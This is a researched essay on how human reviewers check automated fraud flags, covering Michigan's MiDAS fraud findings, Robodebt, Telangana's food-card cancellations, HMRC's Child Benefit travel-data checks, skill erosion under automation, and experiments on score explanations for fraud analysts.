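In late 2016 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency reviewed 22,427 fraud findings that software had made alone. It concluded that 20,965 of them were wrong, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). It then reviewed about 28,000 findings with "some level of staff involvement". The agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives the results up to May, and its *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final results from August.

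| Findings reversed | Software alone | With staff |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2016 | 20,965 of 22,427 (93%) | – |
| May 2017 | – | 6,872 of 14,454 (47.5%) |
| August 2017, final | 85% of 40,195 | 44% of 22,589 |

There is no final figure for the 28,000. The August results cover 22,589 findings that the software had referred to an investigator, and the agency did not explain why the number was smaller. It may have used a narrower definition, since "some level of staff involvement" could include a clerk opening a file. Moving such cases to the software-only group would account for only about 5,400 of the nearly 17,800 cases that group gained, so the agency must also have added cases it had not counted before.

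The well-known 93% reversal rate applies only to the first batch of software-only findings. If that whole batch is part of the final 40,195, the agency reversed about 74% of the rest. The rate may also have been lower for later findings that involved staff. If the 14,454 cases from May are all among the final 22,589, the agency reversed about 38% of the others.

Some accounts apply these percentages to the wrong totals. Kohl's *Automated Stategraft* applies the 93% to more than 60,000 findings. Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017) applies the 85% to all 62,784 cases in the final review. The agency reversed 43,928 of them, or 70%, according to MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017). That total excludes another 4,955 cases because they had already gone through appeals.

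The number 40,000 causes similar confusion. In the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (February 2017), it meant everyone whose case was under review, guilty or not. It is also close to the number of findings that the software made alone. The State of Michigan's *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds* (2019) reports that nearly 40,000 residents had received refunds after the agency reversed the findings against them. The common statement that Michigan wrongly accused about 40,000 people of fraud is therefore roughly right, although the number originally meant something else.

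A reversal doesn't necessarily mean the claimant was entitled to the money. In August the agency said that in most reversed cases, people had received benefits they should not have but had not intended fraud. They may still have owed repayment, but not the penalty.

All these figures also depend on the agency's judgment of its own earlier work. The appeal judges, who were more independent, upheld only 8% of fraud findings, according to a state audit described in FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). However, the other 92% include cases the judges dismissed or sent back to the agency, and people with a good defence were probably more likely to appeal.

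### Did staff halve the error rate?

Staff may well have reduced errors, but the final error rates, 85% without staff involvement and 44% with it, don't establish that they cut the rate roughly in half, because the cases were not assigned at random. The software referred some cases to investigators and decided others alone, and the two groups could have differed from the start. For example, an employer's complaint that a claimant had quit voluntarily gives an examiner a specific allegation to investigate, and such cases may have been stronger than those based only on a mismatch in wage records.

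The reviews covered only findings of fraud and left out every flag that staff had rejected, so it is impossible to tell how much the staff corrected. If every reversed finding was false, 15% of the software-only findings and 56% of the staff's findings were correct. If staff also received flags of the same quality as the software-only findings, they would have had to reject at least 86% of the false flags to reach 56%. That would be impressive work, with almost 62,000 flags rejected on the way to 22,589 findings.

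If 56% of the flags that staff received were already correct, staff who upheld every flag would have produced the same result. A 44% reversal rate is therefore compatible with both excellent review and rubber-stamping. The number of flags that staff rejected would help distinguish between the two.

It is also unclear how much the staff did. In the case of Khadija Cole, one of the five claimants in the lawsuit, employees opened two fraud cases, but the software moved each from "pending adjudication" to "issue closed" within seconds. In another claimant's case, an employee typed in some handwritten answers, and the software issued four findings about four hours later. If the agency counted cases like these as having staff involvement, some of the 28,000 had no meaningful human review.

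In Michelle Davison's case, by contrast, employees' names appear beside every step but one, and the agency's witness said that an examiner had made the findings. The agency had mailed a questionnaire, then a notice, to an address where Davison said she no longer lived. The notice came back as undeliverable. Davison gave a new address when she called about her online account in December 2014, but the agency didn't send the questionnaire again. Two weeks later, it issued another fraud finding and demanded almost $7,000. Davison won on appeal in 2017.

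### When the reviewer applies the same faulty rule

The District Court found that staff used the same logic trees as MiDAS. If a claimant hadn't answered the questionnaire, the rules required both examiners and the software to find fraud. An examiner could therefore read Davison's whole file, follow the instructions exactly and still reach the wrong result.

The most damaging shared rule concerned wages. Employers reported what they had paid each worker over a quarter, but a claimant's right to benefits depended on what the person had earned in each week. When the agency lacked the weekly figures, it averaged:

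assumed weekly wage = wages for the quarter / 13

The electrician Kevin Grifka earned $9,407.13 early in one quarter of 2014 and then lost his job. According to a lawsuit quoted by Bridge Magazine, MiDAS spread this sum over the whole quarter. That gives about $724 a week, including the weeks when he had no work and truthfully reported no wages. Under this rule, anyone who works for part of a quarter and claims benefits for the rest will appear to have hidden earnings, although unemployment insurance exists largely for such people.

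The agency gave wage averaging as the reason for 72% of the reversals it had made in the staff group by May 2017, or about 4,950 cases. The US Department of Labor had disallowed the practice by then, so the agency reversed these findings unless the employer supplied weekly wages, which were often difficult to obtain. Some of these claimants may have concealed earnings, but an average could not prove it. The agency's August statement that most overpaid claimants had simply made mistakes can also be true, despite the apparent conflict, because the staff group accounted for less than a quarter of all reversals.

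A reviewer can't correct this kind of error by checking more carefully, because dividing the same wages by the same 13 weeks always gives the same answer. A reviewer who repeats this calculation scores zero on the measure of discrimination introduced earlier. The reviewer may not be deferring to the computer, although the result looks like automation bias. Someone who decided every case without seeing the computer's answer would reach the same false findings. A second reviewer would too, and the agreement between the two would make a false finding look well supported.

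An examiner who was free to question the rule might have noticed a problem in one notice, which stated that Cole had earned exactly $733.45 every week for three months. CSG, a consultancy, recommended averaging wages when neither the employer nor the claimant gave usable figures. It also urged the agency to change a culture in which "staff is reluctant to render a fraud determination" because of the harsh penalties. It proposed that software recommend a decision and that an examiner who disagreed would need a manager's approval. It is unclear whether the agency adopted the approval step, but it would have made rejecting a fraud flag harder than confirming one.

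CSG's criticism had some basis. According to Bridge Michigan, auditors estimated that staff who hesitated to accuse people had cost the agency between $158 million and $278 million in overpayments over three years. But the same hesitation could have protected people who had made honest mistakes. To miss less fraud without penalising these people, an agency needs better evidence of intent than averaging or an unanswered questionnaire.

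### What contact with the claimant added

Another 15% of the reversals in the staff group, about 1,030 cases, came after the agency reached the claimant and learned something new. In a further 7.5%, the new information had arrived after the original decision and was already on file. Together these make up more than a fifth of the reversals, and staff could correct them by talking to the claimant or checking the file again, without better software.

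Talking to a claimant can reveal errors that recalculation can't, because the claimant may have evidence that isn't in the wage database. Grifka had pay stubs and a layoff notice showing that he had earned nothing while out of work. Any reviewer who compared these with the averaged wages would have seen the mistake, if the rules allowed the documents to count. He took his evidence to an agency office three times and spoke to three employees. By his account, they told him to fill in paperwork that somebody might look at. Meeting the claimant doesn't correct the error if the employee can't or won't reopen the decision.

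The 15% figure probably understates the value of contacting claimants. The agency assigned each reversal only one reason, and claimants could presumably have supplied weekly wages in many of the averaging cases too. The agency also contacted people two to four years later, when some would have lost their records or moved again, so an examiner who telephoned at the time would probably have learned more.

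### Averaging in Australia and field checks in India

Australia's Robodebt scheme made the same arithmetical mistake on a larger scale. The government's benefits agency, Centrelink, compared people's benefit claims with the annual income in their tax records. If someone did not provide payslips, the system spread the year's income evenly over 26 fortnights. A student who had worked all summer and claimed benefits during term would seem to have earned money while on benefits.

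Before the scheme, officers had investigated such mismatches and could ask employers for the missing details. Robodebt removed most of that work and left recipients to disprove the debt. In early 2018, Charette reported that more than 20% of the tens of thousands of notices were sent in error or greatly overstated the debt. In November 2019, the government conceded in the Federal Court that averaging alone could not establish a debt. The following year, it announced refunds of A$721 million on 470,000 debts.

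Michigan's experience suggests that putting the officers back would have helped only if they had again obtained fortnightly wages, which was the valuable part of their earlier work. If they had just approved the system's averages, they would have confirmed the same false debts.

In the Indian state of Telangana, the errors came from matching records to the wrong people. The state used a system called Samagra Vedika, which combined government databases, to identify households that were too well off for subsidised food. Journalists from The Reporters' Collective, writing for Al Jazeera in January 2024, reported that a widow named Bismillah Bee lost her subsidised food because the system had wrongly matched her husband to a car owner with a similar name. Field officers were supposed to verify the system's exclusions, but the journalists found that officials tended to trust its results over evidence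 from the people it excluded.

Telangana cancelled almost 1.9 million food cards between 2014 and 2019. After an activist complained that officials had relied on the computer without checking in the field, India's Supreme Court ordered the state in 2022 to recheck the cancellations. Of the roughly 206,000 applications that officials had processed by July 2022, about 7.5% came from people who were entitled to a card. This figure doesn't measure the software's error rate, because the applicants were not a random sample and the state had also cancelled cards for other reasons.

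A field officer in Telangana was better placed to catch a mistake than an examiner in Michigan, because a home visit can provide evidence that the database lacks. An officer who visited and asked about the car could have corrected the mistake about Bee's husband in minutes. The human check was sound in principle, but it failed because officials did not carry it out or did not believe what they found.

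### After Michigan required staff to decide

The agency switched off MiDAS's automatic fraud findings in August 2015. *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, March 2021) attributes the director's order to employees' warnings that the system was finding fraud too often. Staff could evidently see a pattern across many cases even though the rules gave them little room to correct individual ones. Steve Gray, a law professor, told Bridge Magazine that agency employees had described the problem to him in 2014 but were making no progress inside the agency.

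The federal government then set out what it expected of every state. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Federal Requirements to Protect Individual Rights in State Unemployment Compensation Overpayment Prevention* (2015) says that agency staff must make all fraud findings, because these require judgments about credibility and intent. Follow-up guidance, the U.S. Department of Labor's *Federal Requirements to Protect Claimant Rights in State Unemployment Compensation Overpayment Prevention*, deals with the faulty rules themselves:

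- If a state has only quarterly figures, it may not average them over the weeks. It may average pay over a period of up to a month, but only after trying again to get weekly figures and giving the claimant a chance to respond.
- Staff must try to contact the claimant as well as the employer. A failure to reply may stop current payments, but doesn't prove that earlier ones were wrong.
- Staff must verify a match between databases with the employer, the claimant or another separate source. A second database doesn't count.

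The ban on averaging wages and the duty to verify probably matter more than the requirement for a human decision. If Michigan had only told its examiners to approve each finding, they could have kept averaging wages. The ban removes the cause of 72% of the known reversals in the staff group, and the duty to verify gives a reviewer evidence that the software didn't use.

Michigan also changed its law to ban penalties for a discrepancy found by computer unless someone at the agency has examined evidence of intent, according to MichiganVotes' *2015 House Bill 4982 / 2016 Public Act 522* (2015). The Associated Press (2017) reported that the state shortened the period for pursuing fraud from six years to three. The state later cut the maximum penalty from 400% of the overpayment to 100%. To settle a federal lawsuit in 2017, the agency agreed to send fraud findings by post as well as email, obtain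 weekly wage records and delay collection during appeals.

Compensation took much longer. In January 2024 a state court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people, according to Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*. Kohl wrote the same year that the agency was still collecting on some of the old findings, which it treated as final because the claimants had not appealed in time.

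There is less evidence on whether staff now make better decisions. In the year to September 2016, judges reversed or modified the agency's decision in 41% of all appeals. This figure can't be compared directly with the earlier audit, because it covers every kind of dispute and may not count cases that judges dismissed or sent back.

The new rules required staff to review any accusation of fraud, but during the pandemic a flag could stop someone's payments before anyone had accused them. Bridge Michigan reports that in 2020 the agency flagged 540,000 of 1.7 million claims as possible fraud, and payments stopped for weeks or months. The agency had reason to be cautious, as police warned that criminals might have filed more than 100,000 false claims. But even if the software had flagged all of these, roughly four out of five flagged claims would have been honest.

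Later audits found mistakes in the claimants' favour. The agency paid more than $245 million on ineligible claims between January 2020 and October 2022, according to Michigan Public's *Final UIA audit finds ineligible payments, undercalculated penalties* (2023). Michigan Capitol Confidential reports that auditors also found the agency had set penalties too low at least half the time and might have missed $840 million. The auditors blamed faulty programming in the fraud software, on which the agency still relied heavily. Staff were required to decide who had committed fraud, but this had not ensured that anyone would notice when the computer miscalculated what those people owed.

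## What happens when experienced reviewers are replaced

Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), ran much the same exercise twice, so its case is more informative than Michigan's, where nobody can know what the laid-off staff would have decided. In 2024 experienced staff checked flags against payroll records before HMRC contacted anyone. In 2025 temporary staff did the work, and HMRC moved the payroll check to the end of the process.

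### A pilot with experienced staff

HMRC pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. Claimants generally have to live in the UK, but after a claim for a newborn, HMRC may have no further contact with the family until the child turns 16. A family that moves abroad without reporting it can keep receiving payments for years. *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, describes how HMRC tried to find such families using travel data from the Home Office, the interior ministry.

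The data come mainly from details passengers give before they travel, so they record who intended to fly. A cancelled trip can look like a departure, and someone who flies out and returns by ferry may seem never to have come back. The Home Office told HMRC that it could use the data to start an enquiry, but that the data alone could not show where a person lived.

For the pilot, HMRC sent the Home Office the details of 200,000 randomly chosen claimants. The Home Office flagged 4,262 who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. Basic checks removed 79 of these, including some who had died. Experienced staff then searched the payroll system for evidence of continuing work in the UK and removed another 527, or 12% of those flagged.

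The payroll check takes some judgment because an entry may be an occupational pension, which a person can draw while living in Spain, or a salary from an international employer. A company director can stay on the payroll while living almost anywhere. Staff also had to decide what a gap between payments meant.

HMRC suspended payments to the remaining 3,656 claimants and asked them to prove that they lived in the UK. It found 2,245 of them (61%) ineligible. Even with experienced staff, HMRC had suspended payments to 1,411 people (39%) who were entitled to them. The ineligible claimants were not necessarily fraudulent, since they included people who didn't realise they had to report a move. HMRC also ended payments to people who never replied.

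The payroll check cleared 527 (27%) of the 1,938 matched people whom HMRC treated as eligible. On the measure used earlier, the check's discrimination is therefore at most 27 percentage points. It would be lower if some of the 527 had left the country, but nobody investigated that once the check had cleared them.

### Why the check moved

HMRC had planned to staff the rollout with people from tax credits, a benefit that closed in April 2025, because they had experience of compliance work. They were not available in time, so HMRC used temporary staff. It judged the payroll check too complicated for the temporary staff to do at the start of each enquiry and moved it to the end. The reviewers were inexperienced because HMRC moved experienced staff into reviewing too late, not because it had moved its existing reviewers to other work.

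Operations staff, analysts and policy staff made the decision at a workshop in May 2025. An internal audit later found that no single senior person was in charge of the exercise and that nobody had formally assessed the risks of the change. HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks, gave MPs a somewhat different reason for the change. In the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), the transcript of a January hearing, he said staff were trying to streamline the process as it grew and had wrongly judged that the change would have no material effect. The two explanations are compatible, since dropping a step that new staff can't do is one way to streamline a process, but the staffing account also explains why the step had become an obstacle.

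The judgment is easy to understand, because a claimant gets the same final decision whether the payroll check clears them at the start of an enquiry or at the end. But HMRC suspended payments as soon as it opened an enquiry. A check that could once prevent a suspension now came after it, more like an appeal, and the claimant went without the money in the meantime.

HMRC told the watchdog that it automated none of these decisions and that staff suspended the payments manually. They had a travel match and the results of a few basic checks, most of which had no bearing on where the claimant lived. They could have been as careful as anyone in the pilot and still suspended the same payments, because the process no longer gave them the evidence against doing so.

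The rollout began in August 2025 with a few hundred new enquiries a week and reached 5,240 in the week of 20 October. By the end of that month, HMRC had suspended payments in 23,794 enquiries. Two other changes made matters worse:

- Claimants who had travelled to countries in the European Economic Area received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions, compared with six pages before. HMRC believes that most claimants got the long version. It had not tested the letter or consulted its own customer-service specialists.
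- The Home Office searched five years of travel instead of one. HMRC hadn't planned this and noticed only after the rollout had started. The longer period raised the risk of flagging people over an absence that ended before their child was born.

Experience would not have prevented every mistake. Some people in Northern Ireland fly out of Belfast and return through Dublin and over the land border, which leaves no record of their return. In a September letter to the Treasury Committee, Marks (2026) reports that 744 of the 826 claimants investigated in Northern Ireland (90%) were eligible. The pilot's experienced staff evidently didn't spot the problem. Jonathan Athow, another senior official, told the committee that the pilot had probably included only about 140 cases from Northern Ireland, perhaps too few to reveal it.

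### How much of the harm the missing check explains

The National Audit Office compared the two stages on the same basis, counting every match that HMRC investigated, including those that the payroll check cleared:

| | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Cleared by the payroll check | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Found eligible after an enquiry | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
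| Found ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Undecided in April 2026 | 0 | 628 (3%) |

I don't think the figures support attributing the fall from 54% to 38% to the loss of experienced reviewers.

Both totals include the people the payroll check cleared, whether early or late, so moving the check alone should not change the share found ineligible.

Other changes are more likely causes. A return journey is more likely to be missing from five years of travel records than from one. From late October, HMRC also let claimants confirm by telephone that they lived in the UK, without sending documents, and it attributes the lower share mainly to this. The National Audit Office agrees that the telephone option probably lowered the standard of evidence. If some of the callers had moved abroad, 38% is too low. The pilot's 54% may be too high, because some people who lost their benefit for not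 replying may have missed a letter, as happened in Michigan.

The effect of the missing check is clearer in the number of eligible people who lost their payments. In the pilot, the check spared 27% of the eligible people who would otherwise have lost theirs. In the rollout, which had no early check, HMRC suspended payments to all 14,156 people whom it later cleared. (A press summary from the National Audit Office gives the number as "over 8000", which seems to leave out the 5,327 whom the payroll check eventually cleared.) An early check would have let about 3,850 people keep their payments if it had again spared 27%, or 5,327 people (38%) if it had spared everyone whom the late check cleared.

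On these rough estimates, an early check would have prevented between a quarter and two-fifths of the wrongful suspensions. Most of the others would still have happened, because HMRC suspended first and asked for evidence afterwards, a policy it had justified by the high share of ineligible claims in the pilot. When a flag was false, the timing of the penalty mattered at least as much as who checked it.

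### Why the early results misled people

For several months, the rollout looked far less accurate than it was. Marks's letter gives the results as they stood at different times:

| | Found eligible | Found ineligible | Ineligible, as a share of closed cases | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2,500 | 600 | 19% | 20,800 |
| December 2025 | 12,800 | 1,000 | 8% | 10,000 |
| January 2026 | 13,100 | 5,000 | 27% | 5,700 |
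| February 2026 | 13,700 | 9,600 | 41% | 500 |
| July 2026 | 14,400 | 9,300 | 39% | 100 |

The share rose from 8% to 39% because the two kinds of case close at different speeds. An eligible parent who has lost an income rings up or sends documents quickly. Someone who has left the country often doesn't answer, and HMRC closes the case only after the deadlines have passed. By the end of December, it had closed 93% of the cases that it eventually found eligible but only 10% of those that it found ineligible. If p is the true share of ineligible cases, and c₁ and c₂ are the shares of ineligible and eligible cases closed so far, then

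ineligible share of closed cases = p·c₁ / (p·c₁ + (1 − p)·c₂)

With p at 40%, this gives about 7% for December, close to the published figure.

MPs discussed the exercise in January 2026, when the figures were at their most misleading. Marks told them that HMRC had confirmed 17,048 people as eligible, 71% of the total, and 1,109 as ineligible, just under 5%. The committee's chair, Meg Hillier, said this was a lot of pain to have gone through for 5%. Marks replied that most of the 5,600 open cases involved people who had not responded, and that he expected the final share to be between 30% and 50%. The press focused on the confirmed figures. *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error* (Dunton, 2026) mentioned the open cases, but GB News ran the headline *HMRC slammed for 'egregious error' as 71% wrongly accused*.

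The 71% figure was also miscounted. HMRC discovered that it had included cases it had assessed but never opened, according to *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026), Beyond the Vote's summary of a March letter. The corrected number of eligible people for December is 12,800, more than 4,000 lower than the original figure. In the final count, about 61% of the people whose payments HMRC stopped were eligible, which is still a majority.

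Anyone who measures reviewers by their closed cases can make the same mistake. In December, a manager might have concluded that 92% of the travel flags were false and told staff to clear the rest. It is safer to calculate the range of possible results with the open cases included. Of the 23,800 cases, 1,000 were ineligible and 10,000 were still open, so the final ineligible share could have been anywhere from 4% to 46%.

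### The restored check and the slower restart

HMRC noticed the problem in mid-October, as calls from claimants increased. Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC to the Chair of Treasury Committee* (2025), a summary of an earlier letter, dates the return of the payroll check to 29 October. HMRC trained the new staff to do a simplified version of the check, and by mid-November it had automatically restored 5,327 payments. It also stopped opening enquiries, at which point there were roughly 14,700 matched claimants whose payments it had not yet changed.

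So the temporary staff could do a version of the check after all, within weeks. This suggests that in May HMRC would have done better to simplify the check and train people before the rollout than to move it. The simpler version is less thorough than the pilot's and tends to favour the claimant, so some people who had moved abroad but stayed on a British payroll may have passed it. That seems acceptable when the alternative is to stop the payments of thousands of eligible families.

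HMRC restarted much more cautiously in March 2026, opening 50 enquiries a week at first and 100 a week from the second half of April. A separate team checked the handling of every case. HMRC again did the payroll check first, and claimants had at least a month to reply before it suspended anything. It also added ferry and rail journeys to the travel data, excluded people in Northern Ireland who had travelled to Ireland, and asked for two kinds of evidence instead of four. It told the watchdog that it was gradually bringing in experienced compliance officers.

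By 27 July HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries and closed about 650. Marks reports that almost half of the closed cases were ineligible, compared with 39% in the first rollout. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first rollout's cases included people whom the payroll check cleared late, and HMRC now removes such people before opening an enquiry. Without them, the first rollout's share would be about 51%, so the new figure shows no improvement beyond the effect of doing the check first. The new share may still rise, since five-sixths of the cases were still open and ineligible cases took longer to close last time.

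Claimants are nevertheless much better off under the new process, because an eligible person who replies in time never loses a payment. But the government is saving less than it expected. HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million, compared with the £128 million assumed for the first year, and Marks now expects the five-year savings to fall short of the original £350 million. To make up some of the difference, HMRC is discussing with the Home Office whether to return to searching a longer period of travel, this time with a safeguard for absences that ended before the claim began.

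The National Audit Office recommends that if HMRC lacks suitable staff for an exercise, it should reassess the risks, costs and benefits before deciding whether to go ahead. In 2025 HMRC fitted the process to the staff it had, much as U.S. Bank had capped its alerts to match its number of investigators. HMRC's change harmed honest customers, whereas the bank's caps had let suspicious ones through.

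An organisation can also keep experienced people but take away their means of correcting mistakes. *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border*, from the Information Commissioner's Office, describes a watchlist system, separate from the travel data in the Child Benefit exercise, that the Home Office replaced in October 2024. Under the old system, a dedicated team corrected errors in real time. The new one had no working procedure for reporting errors, and wrong records led officers to detain people for additional checks. In the first ten days, staff sent 87 correction requests to the old team, which could no longer change the records. The Home Office then set up a temporary reporting system, and by March 2026 staff had reported more than 6,500 incidents and the department had removed about 5,000 incorrect records.

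### How automation removes practice

HMRC's shortage of experience arose within a few months. Staff can also lose skills slowly while staying in the same jobs. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the classic account of this in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which dealt mainly with industrial plants. Bainbridge argued that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator to watch the system and take over when it fails. Both tasks require skill, but automation has removed the daily work that maintained it.

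Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may have become a beginner again. People recall most easily what they use often, and they learn which methods work by trying them and seeing the results. Someone who only monitors does neither, so their knowledge fades too. Yet the operator has to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than the routine work did.

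Bainbridge also pointed out that the first people to monitor an automated system have usually done the job by hand, so they bring skills that their successors never get the chance to learn. An organisation could therefore test human oversight in its first years and find that it works, while relying on experience that later reviewers will not have. Bainbridge saw an irony in the fact that the most reliable systems may need the most investment in training, because their operators rarely get to intervene.

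How far this applies to fraud review depends on what the software has taken over. The online merchant's analysts still decide on unclear orders all day, so they get plenty of practice, though little feedback about the honest customers they reject. A bank analyst who receives a finished case from an AI agent is much closer to Bainbridge's operator. The analyst no longer chooses which records to open or works out what is missing. If those skills fade, the analyst will get worse at noticing what the agent's narrative leaves out.

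New recruits may be a bigger problem than veterans. In a Business Today column, a partner at the consultancy KPMG in India argues that credit analysts and claims specialists used to build judgment by doing junior work and having it corrected, and that companies often automate this work first. The column offers no data, and KPMG has an interest in selling advice on the subject. But the mechanism is plausible, and HMRC's experience shows what an employer may do when it needs judgment its staff never acquired.

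Losing a skill is not always harmful. An accountant who has forgotten how to do long division is no worse at the job, because calculators are reliable and always available. The loss matters if the software makes mistakes that only a skilled person would catch, or if the organisation ever has to work without the software.

### Evidence from accountants and doctors

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes an accounting firm whose accountants had relied for years on software that automated the accounting for fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery. When the firm stopped using the software, the accountants discovered that they no longer properly understood how to do the work themselves.

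Rinta-Kahila and colleagues attribute this to a self-reinforcing cycle. As people relied more on the software, they paid less attention to it, made less effort to maintain their own knowledge and checked its output less. Their skills declined, which made them rely on it even more. Neither the accountants nor their managers noticed, because the software kept producing acceptable results. The study reconstructs events at a single firm, largely from interviews, so it can show how skill loss may develop but not how common it is or how much skill each person lost. The case also differs from fraud review, because the accountants struggled to do the task without the software, whereas a fraud reviewer has to catch the software's errors while it is running.

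The best-known measurements come from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to highlight possible growths during bowel examinations. Doctors then used the system in some examinations but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived and the three months after. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

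The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so long experience didn't seem to protect them. But the study did not randomly assign the examinations, and it compared different patients in the two periods. Doctors may also have chosen to use the AI for certain patients, leaving a different mix to be examined without it. The centres performed more examinations in the second period (1,382, compared with 795), and busier doctors may have been less thorough. Even with the AI's help, the doctors found adenomas in only about 25% of patients, a smaller share than they had found unaided before it arrived. Lost skill alone doesn't easily explain this, which suggests that the patients or the working conditions had also changed.

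Three months is also a short time for an expert to lose an ability. The doctors may instead have got used to waiting for the system to highlight something and searched less actively when it was off. Such a habit might be easier to reverse than a loss of knowledge. Likewise, a fraud analyst who has stopped opening the underlying records may start again if the employer requires it and allows the time, but someone who has never learned to read a payroll record for signs of a pension or a foreign employer needs teaching first.

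## Changes to the review and how they performed in tests

To make reviewers look harder at flags, employers can explain why the software raised each one, hide the score until the reviewer has formed a view, warn reviewers about the system's errors, slip test cases into the queue, or send people fewer cases. Researchers have tested explanations on professional fraud analysts, but most of the evidence on the other changes comes from different kinds of work.

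### Explaining the score

Fraud software usually explains a score by listing the features of the case that moved it most, such as a new device or a distant delivery address. Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, tested such lists on three professional fraud analysts, using 1,300 real orders from the online merchant's review band. The analysts saw only the details of each order in the first stage, the risk score as well in the second, and in the third also the six features that had contributed most to the score.

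The analysts' accuracy was 62.0% with the order details alone and fell to 51.0% when they also saw the score. With explanations as well, it was between 56.5% and 59.7%, depending on which of three methods produced them. This was still lower than with no help from the software. Amarasinghe and colleagues later described the gain over the score alone as statistically significant, but it was not significant in the original tests.

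The experiment also differed from the analysts' real work because Jesus and colleagues had changed the mix of orders so that half were fraudulent, compared with about 15% in the real review band. With the score on screen, the analysts approved more than three-quarters of the orders. That might be sensible in their normal queue, but it guarantees many mistakes when half the orders are fraudulent. Accuracy also gives the same weight to a missed $1,000 fraud and a wrongly rejected $10 order.

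Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same three analysts, the real 15% fraud rate and a measure of lost money, which they call percent dollar regret (PDR). It divides the revenue lost through wrong decisions by the revenue that perfect decisions would have brought in:

PDR = [(β + δλ) × value of honest orders rejected + α × value of frauds approved] / [(1 + λ) × value of all honest orders]

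The symbols stand for the merchant's cost estimates given earlier: β is the chance of losing the sale (0.5), δ the chance of losing the customer (0.1), λ the customer's future business as a multiple of the order (3), and α the cost of a missed fraud on the same scale (3). (The paper prints α as −3, but it has to enter the formula as a loss of 3.) With these values, a wrongful rejection costs 0.8 times the order, and an honest order is worth four times its price. For five invented orders:

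| Order | Truth | Decision | Revenue lost | Possible revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | Honest | Approved | $0 | $400 |
| $50 | Honest | Rejected | $40 | $200 |
| $200 | Honest | Approved | $0 | $800 |
| $60 | Fraud | Approved | $180 | $0 |
| $300 | Fraud | Rejected | $0 | $0 |
| Total | | | $220 | $1,400 |

The PDR is $220 / $1,400, or 15.7%, and the analyst was right three times out of five. If the analyst had caught the $60 fraud and missed the $300 one, accuracy would still be 60%, but the loss would be $940 and the PDR 67%.

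In the real experiment, the analysts reviewed 500 orders in each condition. Two of the conditions were placebos. One showed randomly chosen features as the explanation, and the other showed irrelevant ones, such as the last two digits of the customer's internet address.

| What analysts saw | PDR | Seconds per order | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Honest orders rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order details only | 9.5% | 79 | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% |
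| Details and score | 8.9% | 51 | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% |
| Details, score and a real explanation (three methods) | 9.7–11.6% | 58–67 | 80.9–83.2% | 38.4–40.5% | 8.0–12.1% |
| Details, score and random features | 9.0% | 56 | 82.7% | 38.7% | 10.0% |
| Details, score and irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62 | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.5% |

The explanations did not reduce the money lost, and they slowed the analysts down. Placebo explanations, which showed random features, did about as well as real ones. The analysts evidently noticed the difference, because they rated the placebo information as much poorer, but their decisions were no worse. Real explanations also raised the share of decisions the analysts were sure of, from 24% when they saw only the score to between 27% and 36%.

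The accuracy column shows why the choice of measure matters. Approving every order unread would have been 85% accurate, which is higher than the analysts' accuracy in any condition. But if all orders had equal value, it would also have produced a PDR of about 13%, so the analysts' reviews had real financial value for the merchant.

Neither experiment can rule out a small benefit from explanations. Each had only three analysts, who went through the stages in a fixed order, and each condition in the later experiment included only about 75 frauds. The analysts also got no feedback to help them learn how far to trust the explanations. In interviews afterwards, they asked for reasons they could check against other parts of the file, and for a record of how accurate similar explanations had been.

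A larger test later reached much the same result. For *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 people, five of them professional fraud analysts. The cases came from card payments, lending, income prediction and maternal health. They compared eight ways of calculating Shapley values, which divide a score among the features that produced it, with showing no explanation. None of the eight reliably improved accuracy, but three raised the odds of people reporting greater confidence by 49% to 58%. The method that people found clearest did not make them measurably more accurate either, so an employer can't choose a good explanation by asking reviewers which one they like.

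Explanations help in some other tasks. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 420 papers on people working with generative AI and found that people gained more from the AI when it gave explanations, although the comparison was exploratory. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) suggests a reason for the difference. Explanations helped people recognise deceptive hotel reviews, but hardly helped them judge whether a text was positive or negative, because in that task the explanations added little that people couldn't see for themselves. The same was probably true for the merchant's analysts, since the explanation only pointed to data already on their screens.

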